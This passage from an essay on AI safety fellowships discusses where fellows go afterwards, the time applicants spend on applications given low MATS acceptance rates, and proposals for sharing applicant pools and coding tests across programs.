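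There is little evidence on what happens to them. MATS reports that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. Żurek doubts that the figure for all advanced fellowships is much higher, and thinks it could well be lower for short or remote ones. If 80% of this year's research fellows stayed in the field, some 400 to 500 would leave. Nobody seems to have published how much those who leave earn afterwards or how long they take to find work, so the $45,000 in the table could easily be too high or too low.

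The argument is also weaker for some skills than for others. A fellow who learned to manage large experiments will have many possible employers, but someone who spent six years on a theory of trust between AI agents may have few. A fellow could also take a good job making AI models more capable, and people who think faster progress makes AI more dangerous would count that as a loss for the program.

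Most of the people who bear a cost never get a place. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, recorded spending 22 hours on a single application to MATS. In summer 2025 MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who entered its first stage, or one in 23. One applicant's log may not be typical, and about two in five applicants did not complete every stage. But even if the average is only 5 hours, applicants spend about 116 hours for each place, or nearly three working weeks. Repeated rejection is demoralising too, as a reader who was deciding whether to apply points out in *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*

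Programs could reduce this waste by pooling applicants. Żurek suggests that they keep a shared database of promising applicants they rejected, with the applicants' permission, and let someone who narrowly missed a place go straight to the interview stage of another program. When a rejected applicant met the standard, programs could also tell them so and list similar programs that will open soon. If five fellowships shared a two-hour initial coding test, someone who applied to all five would save eight hours, and the organisers would have fewer tests to mark. However, a good candidate who did badly on the shared test might be rejected by all five.
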